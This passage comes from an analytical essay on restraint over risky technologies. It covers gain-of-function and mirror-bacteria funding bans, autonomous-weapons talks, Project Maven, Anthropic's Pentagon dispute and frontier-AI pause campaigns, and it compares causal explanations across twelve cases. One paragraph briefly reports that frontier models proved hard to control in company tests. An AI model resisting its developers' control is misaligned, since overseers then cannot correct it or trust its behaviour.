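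The seven outcomes closely follow a list in the government's 2012 rules, written during the bird-flu dispute. Those rules used the list to choose experiments for review, and only if the experiments involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins. The new policy applies the list to any biological agent and uses it to ban funding. The early debate therefore shaped the wording of the ban, but it took a pandemic and a change of government to bring the ban about.

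### Criticism from both sides

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade and had given an earlier policy an A minus, but he had reservations about the new one. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news extract posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes him as saying that officials could apply it in ways "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thought the new ones aimed to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases.

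The ASM (2026), an association of microbiologists, said it supported strong oversight. But it said the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was unclear, and warned that broad definitions combined with heavy penalties would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. For instance, a scientist who studies how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics might produce one of the seven outcomes during ordinary work. Whether the ban applied would depend on someone's judgement of the possible consequences. A university that could lose five years of funding might refuse to take the risk.

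Allen Segal, the association's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training. He also saw the policy as a step toward holding foreign laboratories to American standards.

The government answered the charge of vagueness by arguing that a list of named pathogens, though clear, misses new ones and lets a scientist make an unlisted virus more dangerous without breaking any rule. Captain Crozier had raised the same problem about bullets at The Hague in 1899. Under the policy, reviewers should weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and drugs, and the development of essential medical products is not banned. The categories could become clear in practice if the independent board makes quick and consistent decisions.

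Lipsitch had called for controls on a small number of experiments, chosen by their danger and reviewed in public. The government's policy went further in some ways but left the boundaries unclear. If his argument had been the main cause of the policy change, the result would probably have looked more like his proposal.

### Research without federal money

The ban applies only to federal funding. Universities and companies that receive federal money for life sciences must check all their research against the definitions and report relevant privately funded work each year, but they only have to stop the federally funded part. The policy encourages organisations that receive no federal money to adopt similar safeguards, and warns that refusing could hurt their chances of grants or contracts later. The administration acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require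 a new law.

An experiment at Boston University in 2022 had already exposed this gap. Scientists there made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus that killed most of the mice they infected. NIH said the university should have consulted it first. The university replied that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiment, and that NIH had not paid for it.

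NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a partial remedy in the form of a draft biosafety policy. The policy would cover all laboratory research with biohazards at any institution receiving NIH money, including projects NIH didn't fund. It would require safety oversight but would not ban dangerous experiments, and it would not apply to companies without NIH grants.

Charo had explained in 2014 why the number of laboratories matters by comparing them to sources of river pollution. A government can regulate a factory by inspecting it, but it struggles to control runoff from thousands of farms. Rules on federal grants work like factory inspections, because the money goes to known institutions. They will become less effective if cheaper equipment allows more people to do this work elsewhere. The policy also doesn't restrict purely computational research unless it involves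 a country or organisation of concern, although it sets up a group to monitor developments in biology and artificial intelligence.

### Putting the policy into practice

The policy required agencies to create the independent board by 18 October and to tell institutions how to comply by 17 November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspended projects would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements, after which they could go through the new review.

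In mid-November the instructions had still not appeared. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, advised institutions to keep watching for them and reported that the suspended projects were still on hold. Some of those projects had been idle for well over a year. On 13 November NIH did issue instructions on a related matter, under which, by July 2027, scientists with federal grants will have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

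Other restrictions came sooner. In October NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wild animals, a ban that researchers thought defeated much of the network's purpose (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)). Collecting a wild virus does not give it new abilities, so the government's caution extended well beyond gain-of-function experiments.

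### Mirror life

Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone could make it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

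In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating a mirror bacterium, one built from reversed versions of the molecules in natural bacteria. They argued that the immune system recognises bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium either, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought such an organism was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support work toward it, but did not want to restrict mirror-image drugs.

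Several of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received federal money for early work toward one and gave up that work after studying the danger. Some other scientists thought the warning was premature, because nobody knew how to build a mirror cell and the warning might slow useful chemistry. The danger is harder to demonstrate than that of bird flu, because there is no mirror bacterium to test.

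Nineteen months later, the July 2026 policy classed creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so barred federal money for it. Opponents of the ferret experiments had waited more than fourteen years for a comparable ban. The absence of anyone with much to lose mattered more here than uncertainty about the harm, which Collingridge's dilemma suggests should hinder such early critics. No company sold mirror bacteria, no patients were waiting for them, and some of the people best placed to defend the research were asking to stop it. Like the governments that banned gas shells in 1899, the United States gave up something it did not yet have. Private and foreign laboratories can still try to create mirror organisms under the ban.

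## Autonomous weapons and frontier AI, 2012 to 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. An armed drone is not autonomous if a pilot watches its camera and chooses what to hit. Some older weapons are autonomous, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into the radar. Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020) counts the Harpy as fully autonomous.

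In November 2012 the Pentagon required its weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define the appropriate level. That month Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A few academics had been warning about these weapons since about 2004, but governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and by May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

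### The laser ban as a model

The campaigners modeled much of their plan on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. They worked through the same treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and wanted governments to add another protocol to it before armies came to rely on autonomous weapons.

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* described for delegates the parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, including a moral one. Since 1899 the laws of war have included the Martens Clause, which says that where no treaty covers a case, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people. Speakers in the 1990s had called blinding abhorrent, and Human Rights Watch thought that letting a machine decide whom to kill offended public conscience too.

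Another parallel with blinding lasers was the risk that the weapons would spread. Experts at a 1991 Red Cross meeting had predicted that rich countries would keep the lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. In 2015 more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics signed a letter predicting that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they needed no rare or expensive materials. Human Rights Watch also argued that a narrow ban would leave useful technology alone, as the laser ban had, and would not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones.

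Human Rights Watch acknowledged that blinding lasers were one kind of weapon and would not have transformed war, while autonomous weapons were a broad class that might. It concluded that this difference made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the same differences made a ban less likely. Drawing on her own study of earlier weapons bans and a similar one by Sean Watts, she listed twelve conditions that help a ban succeed. In her view autonomous weapons clearly met only one of them, an active public campaign. Several of the others show how far apart the two cases were:

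| Condition that helps a ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces have other ways to do the job | Lasers that dazzle temporarily could often replace them | They react faster than people and work where people could not survive |
| People understand the weapon's effects | Blindness was familiar | No other weapon acts so independently |
| The weapon causes needless suffering | Yes, given the alternatives | Not necessarily, since they mainly deliver other weapons |
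| The ban has a clear, narrow scope | It covers lasers designed to blind | Governments disagree about which weapons are "fully" autonomous |

Crootof's conditions are tendencies rather than requirements. The laser ban has no verification either, and most governments gave up landmines despite long use. But the largest military powers kept theirs, which fits her warning that governments rarely give up a weapon they find useful. Crootof was also asking whether governments would ban autonomous weapons, while Human Rights Watch asked whether they should. She still wanted new rules, and thought governments might regulate autonomous weapons even if they refused to ban them.

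Rosert and Sauer compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. They found that the campaign against autonomous weapons had lobbied, recruited allies and educated diplomats about as well as the other two, but had a weaker message. "Blinding is cruel" and "mines maim civilians" describe injuries that anyone can picture, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, and the campaign had no photographs of victims. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound like science fiction, an impression that had also delayed early efforts against blinding lasers.

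The campaign had also borrowed the landmine campaign's argument that the weapons could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Better software could make that argument obsolete. Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide whether someone dies violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Sauer himself belonged to a committee of scholars that had campaigned against these weapons.

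Rosert and Sauer also thought it was a mistake to treat autonomous weapons as a category of weapon, like mines. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and an operator may be able to switch it on or off. A drone that attacks by itself can look exactly like one controlled by a pilot. They therefore suggested requiring human control over the choice of target instead of banning a type of weapon.

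Natalie Nunn, a lawyer, defends the laser precedent in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), but she accepts much of this. She would prohibit systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. She also warns against delay, because targeting software spreads through armies' computers, training and purchasing, which makes it harder to remove than a minefield that deminers can map and clear.

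### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade without starting to negotiate a treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set a 2026 deadline for starting. Before the convention's review conference that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). But the convention's 128 members decided by consensus.

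*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Under the draft at about two in the morning on 21 November, governments were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

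The delegates agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, what it would forbid or how much control a person must keep. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, but Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists said that armies had already used drones that could strike on their own, though only in a few places. If they are right, a strict ban can no longer come before the weapons are first used.

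Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the existing convention, as they did for landmines, though the main military powers would probably stay out. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign had too few supporters for that. Only 30 governments then backed a ban, and none had taken the lead as Canada had on mines. Rosert and Sauer preferred to introduce majority voting in the convention, whose text does not require consensus. Support for binding rules has since roughly tripled, which makes a separate treaty more realistic.

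American plans have a shorter timetable. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) draws on a memo that Vincent obtained, dated 30 November, nine days after the Geneva agreement. Under the memo, a commander must be nominated by 7 January 2027 and operations are to start on 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

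The command will give unmanned weapons a commander, a career path for their operators and a claim on the budget before the diplomats are due to finish their talks. Many of its drones may have human pilots, so it is only partly a program for autonomous weapons. So far the campaign has not changed the weapons programs.

### Google and Project Maven

Companies and their employees have also tried to limit military AI by refusing to supply it. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google supplied software and engineers. Many of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018, and that April more than 3,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned.

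Google's managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The employees answered that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it to help choose targets. In June Google told them it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons, although it would still work with the military in other areas.

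Google's staff had more influence than most protesters because the company needed them. Experienced AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, while Maven was a small part of Google's business. The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon could redirect the work to other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of it, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders identify targets, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

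Like a moratorium, the pledge could last only as long as the company that made it chose to keep it. Google removed it from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

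Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was willing to work with the military and had supplied Claude for classified networks. But it would not allow anyone to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might one day prove important for national defence and did not call them wrong in principle, but he argued that current models were too unreliable to control them. He was also concerned about surveillance, because AI could assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which the law had not anticipated. Pentagon officials said they did not plan to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

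When Anthropic refused to give way at the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits, though it also accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected.

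Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed with each other. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the company applied on 13 October for a rehearing. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

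The case is unfinished, but the Pentagon has continued to use AI, with other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal harmed it far more than leaving Maven had harmed Google, because the government both replaced the company and punished it. If the September ruling stands, other suppliers will have a strong reason not to insist on limits.

### The pause letter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had published the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, released an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The new letter argued that developers were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and that they should use the pause to agree on safety rules that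 outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

Some critics thought the letter exaggerated distant dangers and neglected existing harms, such as biased software and the exploitation of workers. Others doubted that a six-month pause would achieve much. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a pause would simply benefit China.

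No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it kept improving GPT-4. In July, Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, and Anthropic released a new model. Google released its first Gemini models in December.

The developers acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) defended building powerful models by arguing that safety researchers need to study the most capable ones. The company's executives have also argued that if somebody is going to build such systems anyway, it is better for cautious companies to be among the leaders.

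This is a reasonable argument against one company stopping alone, since its rivals could take its customers and staff, much as Palantir took over Google's work on Maven. It is weaker against the letter's proposal that everyone stop together in a way outsiders could check. But nobody had a tested way to check, especially in China, and the letter gave companies no assurance that their competitors would comply.

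Governments took some action that year. Seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, and in October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European Union passed an AI law in 2024, but had proposed it in 2021, before the letter. The letter probably helped make the risks of AI a political issue, but the new regulation had other causes as well, and none of these measures stopped companies from training more powerful models.

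### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported building such systems and scientists broadly agreed that they could be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

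The new demand addressed two objections to the pause letter by replacing the arbitrary six months with conditions for ending the ban and by exempting existing AI products. Nobody had built superintelligence, so in principle governments could ban it before anyone depended on it, as the United States later did when it banned federal funding for mirror bacteria. But unlike mirror bacteria, superintelligence had powerful backers, since several of the world's richest companies were openly trying to build it. It is also hard to distinguish ordinary model improvements from work on superintelligence. By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had imposed such a ban, and both the campaign and AI development continued.

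### The resignations and warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge of public attention. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent but judged the current models to be low-risk.

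By early October David Robinson had also left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. He called the company's safety culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Bengio then published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging others to leave too.

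Resigning can draw public attention and deprive the company of skilled people, but those who leave can no longer object at meetings or see what the next model does. Rotblat faced the same choice at Los Alamos in 1944. He left, and the work continued. A mass departure might have more effect, since a few companies employ many of the world's leading AI researchers, but far fewer people resigned in these cases.

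Many people who stayed were worried too. On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. The article does not establish how many employees held each view, so it is better evidence of serious disagreement than of a majority for stopping.

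OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. That would be a redirection, because the company would still build the models and could use them to develop their successors. By early December neither company had publicly committed to stop training more powerful models.

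## The rival explanations tested against the cases

Each of the seven candidate causes explains some cases well and others badly. They also overlap, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

### Military utility

In 1928 M. W. Royse, who studied the regulation of bombing, concluded from the Hague rules that governments restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Delegates had kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes but condemned expanding bullets and bombs dropped from balloons, which Royse thought inefficient or useless.

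*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015) quotes this rule and finds it roughly right after comparing attempts to ban weapons ranging from crossbows to cluster bombs. Most failed bans concerned weapons that were both very effective and the only way to do a particular job. Crootof thinks eight traits help a ban succeed, including several she later applied to lasers and autonomous weapons, such as a narrow scope and the availability of other means. It also helps if an earlier rule covers a similar weapon and if the governments that have the weapon commit to the ban. Claims that a weapon is cruel or indiscriminate help less than one might expect, because campaigners make them about nearly every weapon. Scharre and Lamberth summarise a similar list by Sean Watts, who adds that governments resist limits on weapons they have already deployed widely and on weapons whose wounds military hospitals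 know how to treat.

Royse's rule fits what happened in eastern Europe after 2022. Five governments that feared a Russian invasion left the landmine treaty, although mines had become no less cruel.

Gas fits the rule badly. It hampers enemy troops by forcing them into masks, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that far more armies would use it if military value were all that mattered. A defender of the rule can reasonably answer that fear of retaliation lowers the value of using gas first, but if "utility" includes everything an enemy might do in response, the rule can explain almost any outcome.

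A weapon's usefulness to one country can also make other countries want to ban it. Britain refused to join the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but by 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported renewing the ban. Officials who have given up a weapon also have reason to call it useless, so judgements of its usefulness are least reliable after the decision.

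### Verification

Arms races are expensive, and rivals would often both be better off if they agreed to stop, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections are often the obstacle. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may also see how well a base is defended or how little ammunition it holds. They must learn enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what they found than keep the agreement.

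Some invented numbers show how this can make a deal impossible even when both sides want one. Suppose that a state under inspection gains 60 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is p, its expected gain from cheating is:

60 × (1 − p) − 40 × p

This is zero when p is 0.6, so the inspections must have at least a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat. The inspecting state gains 50 by keeping the deal, but it could instead break the deal and attack, using what its inspectors have learned. The table shows what attacking would be worth, depending on how many other military secrets the inspectors come across.

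| Chance of catching a cheat | Gain from cheating | Gain from breaking the deal, few secrets exposed | Gain from breaking the deal, many secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 40% | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| 60% | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| 80% | −20 | 45 | 90 |
| 100% | −40 | 50 | 110 |

If the inspections expose few secrets, any level from 60 percent upwards works, because neither state gains by cheating or breaking the deal. If they expose many, no level works. The deal still needs at least 60 percent, but the inspected state cannot safely allow more than 40 percent, because beyond that the other side gains more than 50 by attacking. Coe and Vaynman's full model also lets the two states bargain over how to share the benefits, but it has the same kind of minimum and maximum.

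Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. To verify that the programs had stopped, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons. But that office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

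Inspections that reveal less can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty used more limited inspections. To monitor missile production, American officials had devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

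The 1963 test ban fits this theory best, because it left out the tests that would have required inspectors, and the ban on germ weapons fits it worst, because governments accepted it with no inspections at all. The theory can partly account for this, since a state has less need to monitor others when their cheating would do it little harm, and American officials thought their nuclear weapons could deter a germ attack. But the theory also implies that such a treaty would not restrain a government that wanted to cheat, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale.

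Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to civilian technology. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspections riskier because they expose more unrelated secrets. The two scholars classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
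|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits that states can check from outside: warships |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Limits with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology |

Missiles show how a technology can move between categories. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, which looked nothing like a space centre, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections.

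The only major agreement in the "dead zone" is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider flawed because nobody can verify it. They are less convincing when they count laser weapons as easy to recognise, because these can closely resemble rangefinders. The laser ban probably survived without inspections because few armies wanted the weapons.

### Institutional interests

Another way to explain a program's survival is to ask who would lose money, staff or prestige if it stopped, and whether anyone has offered them something in return. The best evidence for this approach is that the US Senate retreated from a gas ban between 1922 and 1926, once the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemists had organised against it.

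Compensation worked for nuclear testing, both with the Joint Chiefs in 1963 and with the weapons laboratories in the 1990s. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) makes the related point that successful treaties have served several purposes at once. People who disagree about why a limit is good can still vote for it. Supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, for example, used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage together.

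The 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research is the hardest case for this explanation. Virologists had careers, laboratories and a professional association at stake, and the government offered them nothing in return. They lost anyway, because institutions can protect a program only while politicians are willing to listen to them. By then, virologists had lost much of their political support because of the pandemic, and a new administration controlled the agency that funded them.

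### Shock events

Those who stress shock events point out that a warning can circulate for years before an accident makes officials act on it. The 2014 laboratory accidents, which led to the pause in gain-of-function funding, fit this explanation well.

The gas attack at Ypres had the opposite effect, since Britain responded with gas of its own. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 likewise strengthened the case for the hydrogen bomb, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine strengthened the case for mines.

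The difference seems to depend on whom people blame for the shock. The accidents of 2014 happened in American government laboratories, and the fallout of 1954 came from an American bomb, so the obvious remedy was to restrain the program responsible. When an enemy causes the shock, people are more likely to want the same weapon.

### Stigma

The rules on weapons are less consistent than they would be if governments judged weapons only by their usefulness. Scharre and Lamberth note that police may use tear gas on rioters while soldiers may not use it on enemy troops, and that police forces fire expanding bullets that most armies have given up. They trace such rules to older prohibitions, including ancient ones against poison. This supports the view that customary disgust at a weapon can outlast any calculation behind it.

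The rifle-mounted laser is the best example among American programs, because the Pentagon cancelled it even though the new policy against blinding did not rule it out. The hydrogen bomb fits worst, because the government built it despite its own advisers' moral objections. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas by almost any measure, yet the countries that have them consider them too valuable to give up.

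Stigma can also work through fear. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a bayonet with a saw-toothed edge after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners who carried one. The soldiers' disgust was a form of stigma, but Germany was responding to the danger of reprisals.

### Insider access

Access to secret information and to the people who decide may help insiders succeed where protesters fail, but it isn't enough. Insiders succeeded against germ weapons in 1969, but the General Advisory Committee had better access in 1949 and still failed to persuade the government not to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

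Critics of germ weapons could argue that renouncing them would benefit the United States, and the secretary of defense supported them. Most of the advisers of 1949, by contrast, were asking the country to give up a weapon that the Soviet Union might build. Critics with access to officials can get a hearing, but those officials may still have stronger reasons to go ahead.

### Timing

The Collingridge dilemma suggests that critics should speak before money and careers depend on a technology, even though they will have less evidence. Mirror bacteria are the best example of early criticism working. The hydrogen bomb is again the worst fit, because critics also opposed it early and did not stop it.

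Bans on technologies before they are used have a poor reputation because delegates often guess wrong about a technology, as they did with gas in 1899. Defenders reply that even a failed early rule can help later ones, because lawyers and campaigners build on existing law.

The history of bullets supports this view. In 1868 a group of European governments renounced small exploding bullets. When Britain later introduced bullets that expanded in the body, its ministers said these broke no rule because they did not explode, but the ministers struggled to deny that the bullets violated the spirit of the agreement. A ban on expanding bullets followed in 1899, and Britain accepted it in 1907.

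The history of aerial bombing gives weaker support. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons expired after five years, and the major powers did not generally renew it. Jurists drafted rules on air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. States did not formally agree on rules for air attacks against targets on land until 1977, after bombers had destroyed cities across Europe and Asia. The early rules may have preserved the idea that bombing civilians needs an excuse. But almost every modern rule has a precedent, so it is hard to show that the 1977 agreement depended on the earlier rules.

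### Comparing the cases

The table below checks twelve cases for each of the seven causes. "Yes" means the cause clearly favoured restraint, "partly" means it did so weakly or people disagreed, and "no" means it was absent or worked against restraint. For research, "low utility" means sponsors expected little benefit.

| Case | Outcome | Low utility | Easy to verify | Shock | Interests weak or compensated | Stigma | Insider access | Early |
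|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Went ahead | no | no | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Went ahead | partly | partly | no | no | partly | yes | yes |
| Open-air nuclear tests, 1963 | Redirected | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Ended | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | yes | no |
| American nuclear tests, 1992–1996 | Ended | yes | partly | no | yes | partly | partly | no |
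| Chemical arsenals, 1990s | Banned | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Rifle-mounted laser, 1995 | Ended | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Landmines, 1997 treaty members | Banned | partly | partly | no | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Gain-of-function research, 2026 | Lost federal funding | partly | partly | yes | no | partly | partly | no |
| Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Barred from federal funding | yes | partly | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
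| Autonomous weapons, to 2026 | Continuing | no | no | no | no | partly | no | partly |
| Frontier AI, to 2026 | Continuing | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

The table shows that insider access is not enough to stop a program, since the hydrogen bomb's critics had it and failed. Nor is easy verification necessary, because the United States ended its germ weapons and rifle-mounted laser programs without it. No sponsor in these cases gave up something it still considered highly useful.

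The table cannot separate causes that occur together. In all five cases where utility was clearly low, the interests defending the program were also weak or compensated. Armed forces may give up weapons they do not need, or perhaps people insist that a weapon is needed only when an institution depends on it. Even if each of the seven causes is coded only as yes or no, they can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only twelve cases.

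The cases are not independent, either. The American government alone made the decision in at least half of them, and campaigners copied one another, as the opponents of autonomous weapons copied the campaign against laser weapons. The entries are also judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended, so it is tempting to rate a weapon's utility as low if the weapon disappeared.

The table has no column for argument because critics objected in all twelve cases. Comparing the cases therefore cannot show what would have happened if nobody had objected.

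### A wider list of attempts

Restraint looks common in Scharre and Lamberth's list of 44 attempts to control weapons, which range from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. By their ratings, 29 had at least some success, six failed, another six were short-lived or later collapsed, and the results of three are unknown.

But several of the successes, such as the bans on weapons on the moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed, required governments to give up very little. The ratings are also generous if success means changing a program. Limits on nuclear testing count as "generally successful", although the 1963 treaty only moved the tests underground. So does the Biological Weapons Convention, despite the Soviet program. Most importantly, the list covers attempts at restraint between states, so it leaves out critics whose objections never led to such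 an attempt, including those who opposed the hydrogen bomb.

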